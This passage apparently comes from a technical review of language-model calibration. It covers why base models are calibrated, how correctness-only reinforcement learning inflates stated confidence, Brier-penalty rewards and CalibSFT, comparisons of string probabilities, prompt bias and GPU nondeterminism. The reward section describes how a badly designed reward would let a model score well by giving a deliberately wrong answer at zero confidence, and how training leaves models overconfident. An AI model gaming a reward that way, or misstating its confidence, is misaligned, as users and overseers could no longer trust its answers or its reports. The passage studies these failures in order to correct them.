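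Training adjusts a base model to reduce its loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the text that comes next. Suppose that whenever the strings expressing the model's most likely answer have a total probability of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each of those strings by 0.6/0.7, and of every other string by 0.4/0.3, would keep the total at 1. The log-probability of the true answer would fall by 0.154 in 60% of cases and rise by 0.288 in the other 40%, so the average loss would fall by about 0.023. If the answer had been right 70% of the time, any such rescaling would have raised the loss.

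Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when its loss can't be reduced by any rule that changes the total probability of the most likely answer by an amount that depends on that total.

The rest of the argument is less certain because it assumes that base models finish training with no easy way left to reduce their loss. This is plausible, since developers closely watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise, but researchers have proved only weaker, related claims.

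The reduction must also be easy for the model to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards. An answer that begins with "It's" could go on to name any city, so the right change depends on what is likely to follow. The network therefore needs to estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer, but not which answer is correct. This is easy for the capital of France, but in a long calculation the network usually cannot predict its result until it has done the work.

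Three predictions follow:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Training with rewards can break calibration, because it does not minimise the loss in the argument.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, can break calibration even in base models.

### Testing the predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and hard factual questions (SimpleQA). Each model answered each question 50 times at temperature 1, in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after chain-of-thought reasoning.

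Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated, although they were in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues.

This result supports comparing probabilities across fields, because it holds on each dataset separately. If such a base model gives a particular answer to a trivia question in 72% of samples, and a particular answer to a school mathematics problem in 64%, the trivia answer is on average more likely to be right.

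Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Calibration depended on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same loss as text prediction. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning models that take images as well as text improved their calibration on more datasets than it harmed, which also fits the theory.

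With chain-of-thought reasoning, base models were no longer calibrated on mathematics and became underconfident. Suppose that 30 of 50 lines of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. The right answer then has only 60% agreement. If this is typical, answers with 60% agreement are almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition-level ones. For such a model, an answer with 60% agreement on a school problem could be more likely to be right than one with 80% agreement on a competition problem.

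Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They attached a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a school mathematics question alone. Models that learned to predict this distribution well tended to be better calibrated.

The theory covers only sampled agreement, and only questions that resemble the training text. A model that matches the text will not match the truth where many people repeat a misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their prompts listed the possible answers for the model to choose from.

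### Why a reward for right answers does not reward honest confidence

Today's reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions, the program marks them, and training makes the right ones more likely. The reward z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and any confidence c that the model states has no effect on it. A lucky guess stated at 99% gets the same reward as a sound answer stated at 99%, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether the model stated 99% or 5%.

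Sampled agreement fares worse because the reward pushes it up. Suppose that, given everything the model can work out, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A calibrated model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases, while a model that always gives A is right in 60%. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards 100% agreement on an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that a model can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on a single right response, and that nothing in the reward encourages it to keep any variety.

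Damani and colleagues change the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

R = z − (c − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², or 2c − c², and a wrong answer earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The term (c − p)² is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.27 for 0.9, and 0.20 for 1. When c = p, the average reward is p², which increases with p, so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be right.

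The reward has to include both the correctness term z and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score. Combining z with a logarithmic penalty could also favor such an answer. It would earn 0, while an honest report on an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. With z and the Brier penalty, an honest report on an answer with probability p of being correct earns p² on average, which is never negative.

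The reward calibrates only the stated confidence. In the example with A and B, the best policy is still to answer A every time, now with a stated confidence of 60%. Sampled agreement would be 100%, which is 40 points higher than the stated confidence, even after perfect training.

### The measured effect on confidence

Three studies measured stated confidence before and after both kinds of training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions to vary the model's uncertainty. The other two studies, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), trained the newer Qwen3-8B on different sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the ECE on questions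 from the same field as the training and from other fields.

| Study | Test questions | Before training | Reward for correctness only | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Same field | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Other fields | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee | Same field | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Other fields | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
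| Wang and colleagues | Same field | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | Other fields | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

In all three studies, training that rewarded only correctness lowered the ECE on questions from the training domain and raised it on others. The ECE can fall without the model becoming less confident. In the study by Damani and colleagues, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, closer to a confidence that was already too high, while accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. After this training, the ECE equalled one minus the accuracy on both sets of questions and the AUROC was 0.50, the same figures that a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

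The high ECE before training is consistent with the good calibration of base models in the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. Those tests measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers, and learning to predict text doesn't specifically train a model to write accurate percentages about its own answers.

Token probabilities also became more extreme. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, and its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five benchmarks. The ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose by 11 points. Under the published formula, overconfidence cannot exceed the ECE, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged over the overconfident bins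 alone. For stated confidence, the overconfidence measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.609 to 0.532. The evidence that overconfidence grows is therefore mixed in the field a model is trained on, and more consistent in other fields.

Extreme token probabilities can still be informative. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that single token probabilities on mathematics problems can be poorly calibrated and bunched near an extreme, but that patterns over the whole line of reasoning are more reliable. Recalibration also recovered useful information from poorly calibrated measures.

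The Brier penalty reduced the ECE in every row of the table. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward on factual questions and cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

### Confidence that stays near the top

A reward can only teach a model about the confidence values it writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. All three models usually gave one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5.

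They show why reinforcement learning has trouble changing this. Suppose a model can write several confidence values and writes the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the average reward for writing cᵢ, and J the average reward over all the values, weighted by their probabilities. If the logit of cᵢ rises slightly, J changes at the rate

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Training pushes a model toward or away from writing a particular probability. The strength of the push depends on how much better that probability does than average and on how often the model already writes it. For example, a model might write 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1% for a kind of answer that is right 30% of the time. The push toward the correct value, 0.30, is then only 0.004. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong. Training also works from small groups of responses.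 With eight responses per question, the number that Ma and colleagues use, 92% of groups would not contain 0.30.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but the model still wrote few distinct probabilities and its AUROC did not improve during the run. On the test benchmarks, however, the trained model had a higher AUROC than the original (0.82 against 0.72 in mathematics), so RLCR was of some use for ranking answers.

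The trained model's confidence also responded too little to difficulty. Between the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, accuracy fell by 39.1% but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but either way confidence fell only about a quarter as much as accuracy. If they are percentage points, a model with 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence on MATH-500 would have 51% accuracy and 80% average confidence on MinervaMath. Its confidence would then be about 30 points too high, far more than the 8 points between 0.72 and 0.64.

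### Methods for keeping confidence informative

Wang and colleagues propose a training stage before reinforcement learning, called CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values. The original model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the targets are 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones, and their average is still the success rate, 0.6. Across all questions, 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence targets from all the selected responses, but the reasoning only from the right ones.

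Wang and colleagues added the CalibSFT stage to five reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration. Each cell shows the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other fields | AUROC, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
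| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

Every figure improved, and average accuracy rose by more than a point. But an ECE of 0.17 to 0.19 in other fields is still about twice the gap between 0.72 and 0.64. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the ECE in other fields from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so reinforcement learning was needed to rank answers well.

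The most relevant result for comparisons between fields is the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across benchmarks. With RLCR alone, it was 0.77 across eight mathematics benchmarks and 0.51 across eight others. Adding CalibSFT raised it to 0.96 and 0.73. Eight benchmarks are few for estimating a correlation, but it rose in both groups for all five methods.

Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident and a single reward governs both accuracy and calibration, the changes that improve one conflict with those that improve the other. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and each reward affects only its own tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 60.4%,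 or 57.4% when the model also had to state a confidence. In other studies, training for calibration reduced accuracy less or not at all. Damani and colleagues lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA by adding the Brier penalty, and Wang and colleagues gained about a point in mathematics.

Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence in its reasoning. They penalise the model if this second confidence is high when the answer is wrong, or if it differs from the first when the answer is right. Qwen3-8B's ECE in other fields was 0.17 with this method, compared with 0.22 with RLCR.

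*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written number with a method called CREDO. It sets aside two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and divides the probability of the first by the sum of the two probabilities. The result varies continuously, so training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to write a better number. A model trained with CREDO on programming had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.205 for DCPO. Fan and colleagues also found that written confidence leaves out information. Replacing the number written by a correctness-trained model with the average of the numbers it might have written raised the AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without any retraining, but hardly changed the ECE.

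Most of these training experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in size in the much larger commercial models. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well calibrated, so post-training does not always leave a model badly overconfident. But Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse, so we cannot assume that a recent commercial model is well calibrated.

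## Can token probabilities from two different texts be compared?

The probability a language model gives a text depends not only on whether the text is true, but also on its length, its wording, the number of other acceptable answers and the instructions before it. When two texts differ in these other ways, the one with the higher probability isn't necessarily more likely to be true.

### Length

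If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a string probability of 0.81 and a five-token answer has a string probability of 0.59, only because the second answer is longer. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for both.

This kind of length normalisation removes the penalty for extra tokens, but it also hides where in the answer the uncertainty lies. For example, a one-token answer might have a probability of 0.6, while a four-token answer has 0.4 for its first token and 0.99 for each of the other three, which only complete a name. The string probabilities are 0.60 and 0.39, but the geometric means are 0.60 and 0.79. Normalisation puts the longer answer ahead because its three near-certain tokens raise the mean.

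*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of scoring the options in multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Neither the string probability nor the average log-probability per token was always better. The largest GPT-3 chose the right continuation of a passage in the HellaSwag test 77.2% of the time with the average and 57.6% with the string probability. On easy school science questions, it was right 67.0% of the time with the average and 73.5% with the string probability. The paper suggests that normalising by length helps partly because longer texts tend to be rarer. If most tokens are about equally common, a longer text is rarer whatever the question, and dividing by length partly corrects for that.

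### Competing wordings

One question in these tests asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The sensible choice is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "Bathtub" and "A bathtub", which are not on the list. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In another of their examples, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

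Their correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral text from the same kind of task, such as "? the answer is:". They call the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y | d)]

Here x is the question, y the answer and d the neutral text. In an invented example, "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral text, and "Puddle" has probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005. "Puddle" has the higher string probability, but "Whirlpool bath" is 100 times as likely after the question as after the neutral text, while "Puddle" is only 4 times as likely.

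On 16 sets of questions, PMI was the best score or tied for best more than 60% of the time for every model size. On one set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. These models are old, but strings also compete for probability in newer ones, because the probabilities of all possible strings must add up to 1.

Holtzman and colleagues also removed the competition by swapping the order of the cause and the effect. After "The bar closed because", the log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first wording was about 55 times as probable, although both are good explanations. When they put the explanation first and scored "the bar closed" instead, its log-probability was about −12 in both cases. The same text was scored both times, so its wording could not cause a difference.

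PMI was designed for choosing between answers to one question, and it doesn't make answers to different questions comparable. It uses the ratio of an answer's probability after the question to its probability after a neutral text, which can't exceed 1 divided by the probability after the neutral text. An answer with a probability of 0.5 after the neutral text can at most double in probability, even if the model becomes certain of it. An answer that starts at 0.0001 can become a thousand times more likely and still reach only 0.1.

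### Several right answers

Probability also splits when a question has more than one right answer. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni et al., 2026) compares two questions that a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model outputs "acetaminophen" 18 times, so sampled agreement is 0.9. When asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it outputs "acetaminophen" 6 times and "ibuprofen" 12 times. Agreement for "acetaminophen" falls to 0.3, although the answer is just as correct.

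To measure the effect, Wang, Ni and colleagues wrote 12,000 factual questions in six fields, including award winners, rivers and mathematics. Each question has one, two, four or six right answers, and questions in the same field share templates. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent.

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
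| Sampled agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Score from the answer's token probabilities | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Accuracy rises from left to right while all three measures of confidence fall. Someone who used these measures to compare an average one-answer question with an average six-answer question would therefore wrongly expect the model to be more accurate on the one-answer question. This is clearest with agreement, which fell almost three times as much in the 70-billion-parameter model as in the 8-billion one, perhaps because a larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates between them.

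Wang, Ni and colleagues propose adding the probabilities of the different answers in the sample. In the headache example, this would restore the 0.9. Adding could in principle also give a high score to a model that splits its probability between two answers that can't both be right, but they report that the method still worked well on questions with a single answer.

Yes-or-no questions largely avoid the problems of answer length and competing wordings. For example, "Will it rain in Lisbon on Saturday?" and "Will the home side win?" have the same two short answers, so these problems have little effect on token probabilities of 0.72 and 0.64 for "Yes".

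### Message and form

Linguists have studied the comparison of string probabilities in detail, but to learn about grammar rather than truth. One test of whether a model has learned the rules of a language is whether it gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that this generally reveals more than asking the model in words. But a grammatical sentence can still be improbable, as in Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

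Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain when the test works. They imagine a writer who has a message m and either expresses it correctly (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over all messages and both cases:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

P(m) is how likely a writer is to want to express the message, P(g | m) is how likely the writer is to get the grammar right or wrong, and P(s | m, g) is how likely the string is in that case. Hu and colleagues assume that mistakes are rare and about equally common for all messages. They also assume that a sentence doesn't closely resemble others with much more probable messages. The sum then simplifies. For a grammatical sentence s, and a version s′ of it with one mistake,

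log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

where ε is the small probability of a mistake and c is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, so the difference between the two sentences depends only on the mistake.

When two sentences say different things, the difference between their probabilities also reflects how common each message is. If a mistake makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, a common message might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ when expressed correctly and 10⁻⁹ with a mistake, while a rare message might have probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹³. The correct sentence is more probable within each pair, but the faulty sentence with the common message is ten times as probable as the correct sentence with the rare one.

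Hu and colleagues show this with GPT-2 and the eight strings formed by combining "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

The theory makes three predictions:

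- The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a matched pair should rise and fall together from pair to pair, because both depend on the same message.
- Within pairs, the difference in log-probability should follow the difference in how acceptable people find the sentences.
- When all the sentences are mixed together, probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly.

Hu and colleagues tested these predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2, Llama-3-70B and two models trained on Chinese. The two log-probabilities in a pair were strongly correlated, as the first prediction requires. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs that a separate model rated less similar in meaning. Differences in log-probability also correlated with human ratings in both languages. This correlation was generally weaker for less similar pairs in English,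 but not clearly so in Chinese.

The test of the third prediction pooled the English sentences and compared five scores, including the string probability, the average log-probability per token, and a version of that average corrected for how common each token is. No score had an AUROC above 0.75 for distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, though the two averages did better than the string probability. Within the original pairs, the models ranked the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

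The probability of a message in this theory is the chance that someone will express it, not the chance that it is true. "Lisbon has fewer than 40 million inhabitants" is certainly true, but hardly anyone would write it. Holtzman and colleagues similarly point out that models learn what people are likely to write.

### The argument over a threshold

Evelina Leivada and two co-authors argued in 2024 that matched pairs make the test too easy. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a correct version beside it. They reasoned that if string probability reflects grammatical knowledge, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

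Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, looked for such a boundary in eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences and changed the last words of each in four ways. One was "John was craving a glass of cold water", and its variants end in "cold beer" (less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (pragmatically odd, since people can drink tears but would hardly crave them) and "cold laptops" (semantically odd, since nobody can drink laptops).

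The measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the string probability. If surprisal were a sign of bad grammar, the ungrammatical sentences should have had the largest increase. Their surprisal was higher than that of the ordinary and less frequent sentences, but in all eight models the semantically odd sentences had a larger increase than the ungrammatical ones. The increase for the pragmatically odd sentences was about the same as for the ungrammatical ones in seven models and larger in the eighth, a version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The values overlapped so much that no cut-off could pick out the ungrammatical sentences.

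Leivada and colleagues compare the method to judging how salty a dish is from the faces of people eating it. Too much salt makes people grimace, but so does too much oregano. If every dish is either too salty or normal, a grimace will seem a reliable sign of salt. They object that tests with only grammatical and ungrammatical sentences likewise exclude every other cause of a low probability.

Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the missing threshold, and they argue this without an experiment. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and a model gives at least some ungrammatical sentences a probability above zero, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than any one of those ungrammatical sentences. They also reject the demand that models and people take the same test, arguing that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it. They point out that one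 would not judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube.

The theory also accounts for the "cold laptops" example. "Water cold" keeps the message but adds a grammatical mistake, while "cold laptops" is grammatical but replaces the message with one that people hardly ever express. The theory doesn't imply that a mistake must lower the probability more than a strange message does. So the two groups largely agree about the measurements but disagree about what would count as knowing grammar. Leivada and colleagues are right that we can't tell from a low probability alone what caused it, but Hu and colleagues are also right that a comparison can isolate one cause if the two sentences are alike in every other respect.

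Hu and colleagues leave open why models almost always write grammatical sentences even though their probabilities only poorly separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones. Part of the explanation may be that a model chooses each token from alternatives that follow the same text, so its choices are always between closely matched candidates.

The same reasoning applies to facts. "*Fight Club* came out in 1999" and "*Fight Club* came out in 1998" have the same length, form and subject. If a model gives the first a higher probability after the same prompt, that is reasonable evidence of what it has learned about the date. But "It will rain in Lisbon on Saturday" and "The home side will win on Saturday" have too little in common for their string probabilities to show which event is more likely.

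When two statements can't be matched, one can score the same text after each of them, as Holtzman and colleagues did with "the bar closed". P(True) does this with the token "True". The text before that token still differs between statements, though, and also affects the token's probability.

### The prompt's own bias

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), the best-known early study of these effects, tested GPT-3 on prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new case. One prompt contained a negative film review and a positive one, each with its label, and asked for the label of a third text. When the third text was just "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although there was nothing to judge.

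Zhao and colleagues found three sources of bias in GPT-3's answers. The model tended to repeat the label that appeared most often in the examples, and it also tended to repeat the label nearest the end of the prompt. After three positive examples followed by one negative example, almost 90% of its answers were "Negative". It also favoured words that are common in its training data. In a test where 14 topics appeared equally often, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With one set of four examples, changing only their order raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

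Zhao and colleagues correct the bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability after the empty input. If a real review gets 0.70 for "Positive" and 0.30 for "Negative", dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 1.13 and 0.79, which become 0.59 and 0.41 after rescaling to sum to 1. With two labels, the correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds of "Positive", here 0.48. They call this contextual calibration and distinguish it from calibration in the statistical sense. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

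A bias of this size could reverse the order of the two forecasts. Suppose that, on an empty input, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 61.8% with the rain prompt and exactly 50% with the match prompt. The correction then lowers the rain forecast from 0.72 to 0.61, below the match forecast, which stays at 0.64. If both prompts had the same bias, the correction would lower both numbers but keep their order.

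The correction relies on the empty input being neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a counterexample from tasks that ask whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", the model may label them a match because they are identical, so the correction can add a new bias. Forecasts raise another problem because "Yes" and "No" need not be equally likely when nothing is known. If most of the events people ask about do not happen, an unbiased model should lean towards "No".

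### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the preceding text alone can change a token score. They tested five open post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science), TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. Each of the 20 pairings of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 questions. One prompt asked the model for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the guess, the stated probability and the correct-or-incorrect label fixed, placed the same guess after other prompts, and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time.

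| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question alone, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

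The average score for the same answers rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The low scores were probably low because a chatbot that sees only a question often answers in a full sentence, so a bare name is an improbable start even when it is correct. An instruction to be brief makes full-sentence answers much less likely.

The change in AUROC, from 0.568 to 0.757, is more serious because it means the prompt changed the order of the scores as well as their level. The score was little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones after the bare question, and it was better after the original prompt in all 20 settings.

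The average calibration error (ECE) was almost the same in the two extreme cases, 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, but the errors were in opposite directions. The average score was below the share of right answers in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

The prompt also changed how the token score compared with stated confidence. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which on average was better than the token score after the bare question and worse than the token score after the original prompt. Kim and Kang counted a reversal in a setting only when the 95% intervals supported a winner under both prompts. By this rule, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings under AUROC and in 8 under ECE. A researcher could therefore find either signal better for the same answers, depending on the prompt.

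Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply hardly mattered. Asking for a probability as well had a small effect on the ranking, and that effect depended on the order in which Kim and Kang made the edits.

They also compared two answers by the same model to the same question, one written under the original prompt and one under the short-guess instruction. When both were scored after the question alone, their average scores differed by only 0.008. When both were scored after the original prompt, the answer written under it scored 0.187 higher. A high token score can therefore partly reflect that the answer was written under the same prompt used to score it, and a threshold set on a model's own answers will be too strict for answers from elsewhere.

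Recalibration does not solve the problem unless the prompt stays the same. Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the scores that answers received after one prompt, then applied it to the scores of the same answers after a different prompt. In all 20 settings, the Brier score was higher, and so worse, than with a correction fitted to the second prompt. With the more flexible of their two methods, Brier scores were only 0.170 to 0.196 when the correction matched the prompt, and using the other prompt's correction raised them by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other.

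The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B, so size alone doesn't remove it. It was weaker in base models, where the original prompt improved the ranking in only 9 of 20 settings. The effect was also small for most models when they chose a letter from a list of options. There the AUROC moved by 0.043 on average, and neither signal overtook the other by that measure. This fits the competing-wordings explanation, since a single letter leaves little room for alternative wordings. Kim and Kang didn't test closed commercial models, long answers or answers that follow written reasoning.

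Their results also show that comparing token scores across different questions is somewhat informative. When answers were scored after the prompt that produced them, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 76% of the time, even though the answers differed in length and wording. But that figure comes from short answers to one kind of question, all with the same prompt.

### Identical queries

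Even the same text after the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. In BF16, the smallest number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

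A model computes its logits through huge numbers of such additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many parallel units. To save time, providers process several users' requests together in a batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how batch size changes the way the processor splits up the sums, and therefore the order of the additions. The probabilities computed for one user's request can thus change slightly depending on how many other requests are in the batch.

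Yuan and colleagues show how this affects a single token. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question and preceding text, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Both probabilities moved by about 3 points, enough to make "have" the more probable token. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most probable token, so the two answers continued differently from there.

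*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of token probabilities. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, repeating each test 50 times with different questions in the rest of the batch. For each generated token, they recorded the ten most probable candidates and the gap between each candidate's highest and lowest probability. About 90% of these gaps were below 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% reached 5 points.

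These figures make the effect look smaller than it is for a probability such as 0.72. About 90% of the recorded probabilities were below 0.1, and many of the others were close to 1, where the variation is tiny. The variation was much larger between about 0.2 and 0.8. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at all probability levels, and that the softmax formula makes the resulting probabilities vary by different amounts. With two candidates, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.50 rises by about 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.72 by about 2 and one of 0.99 by about 0.1, although the log-odds rise by 0.1 in all three cases.

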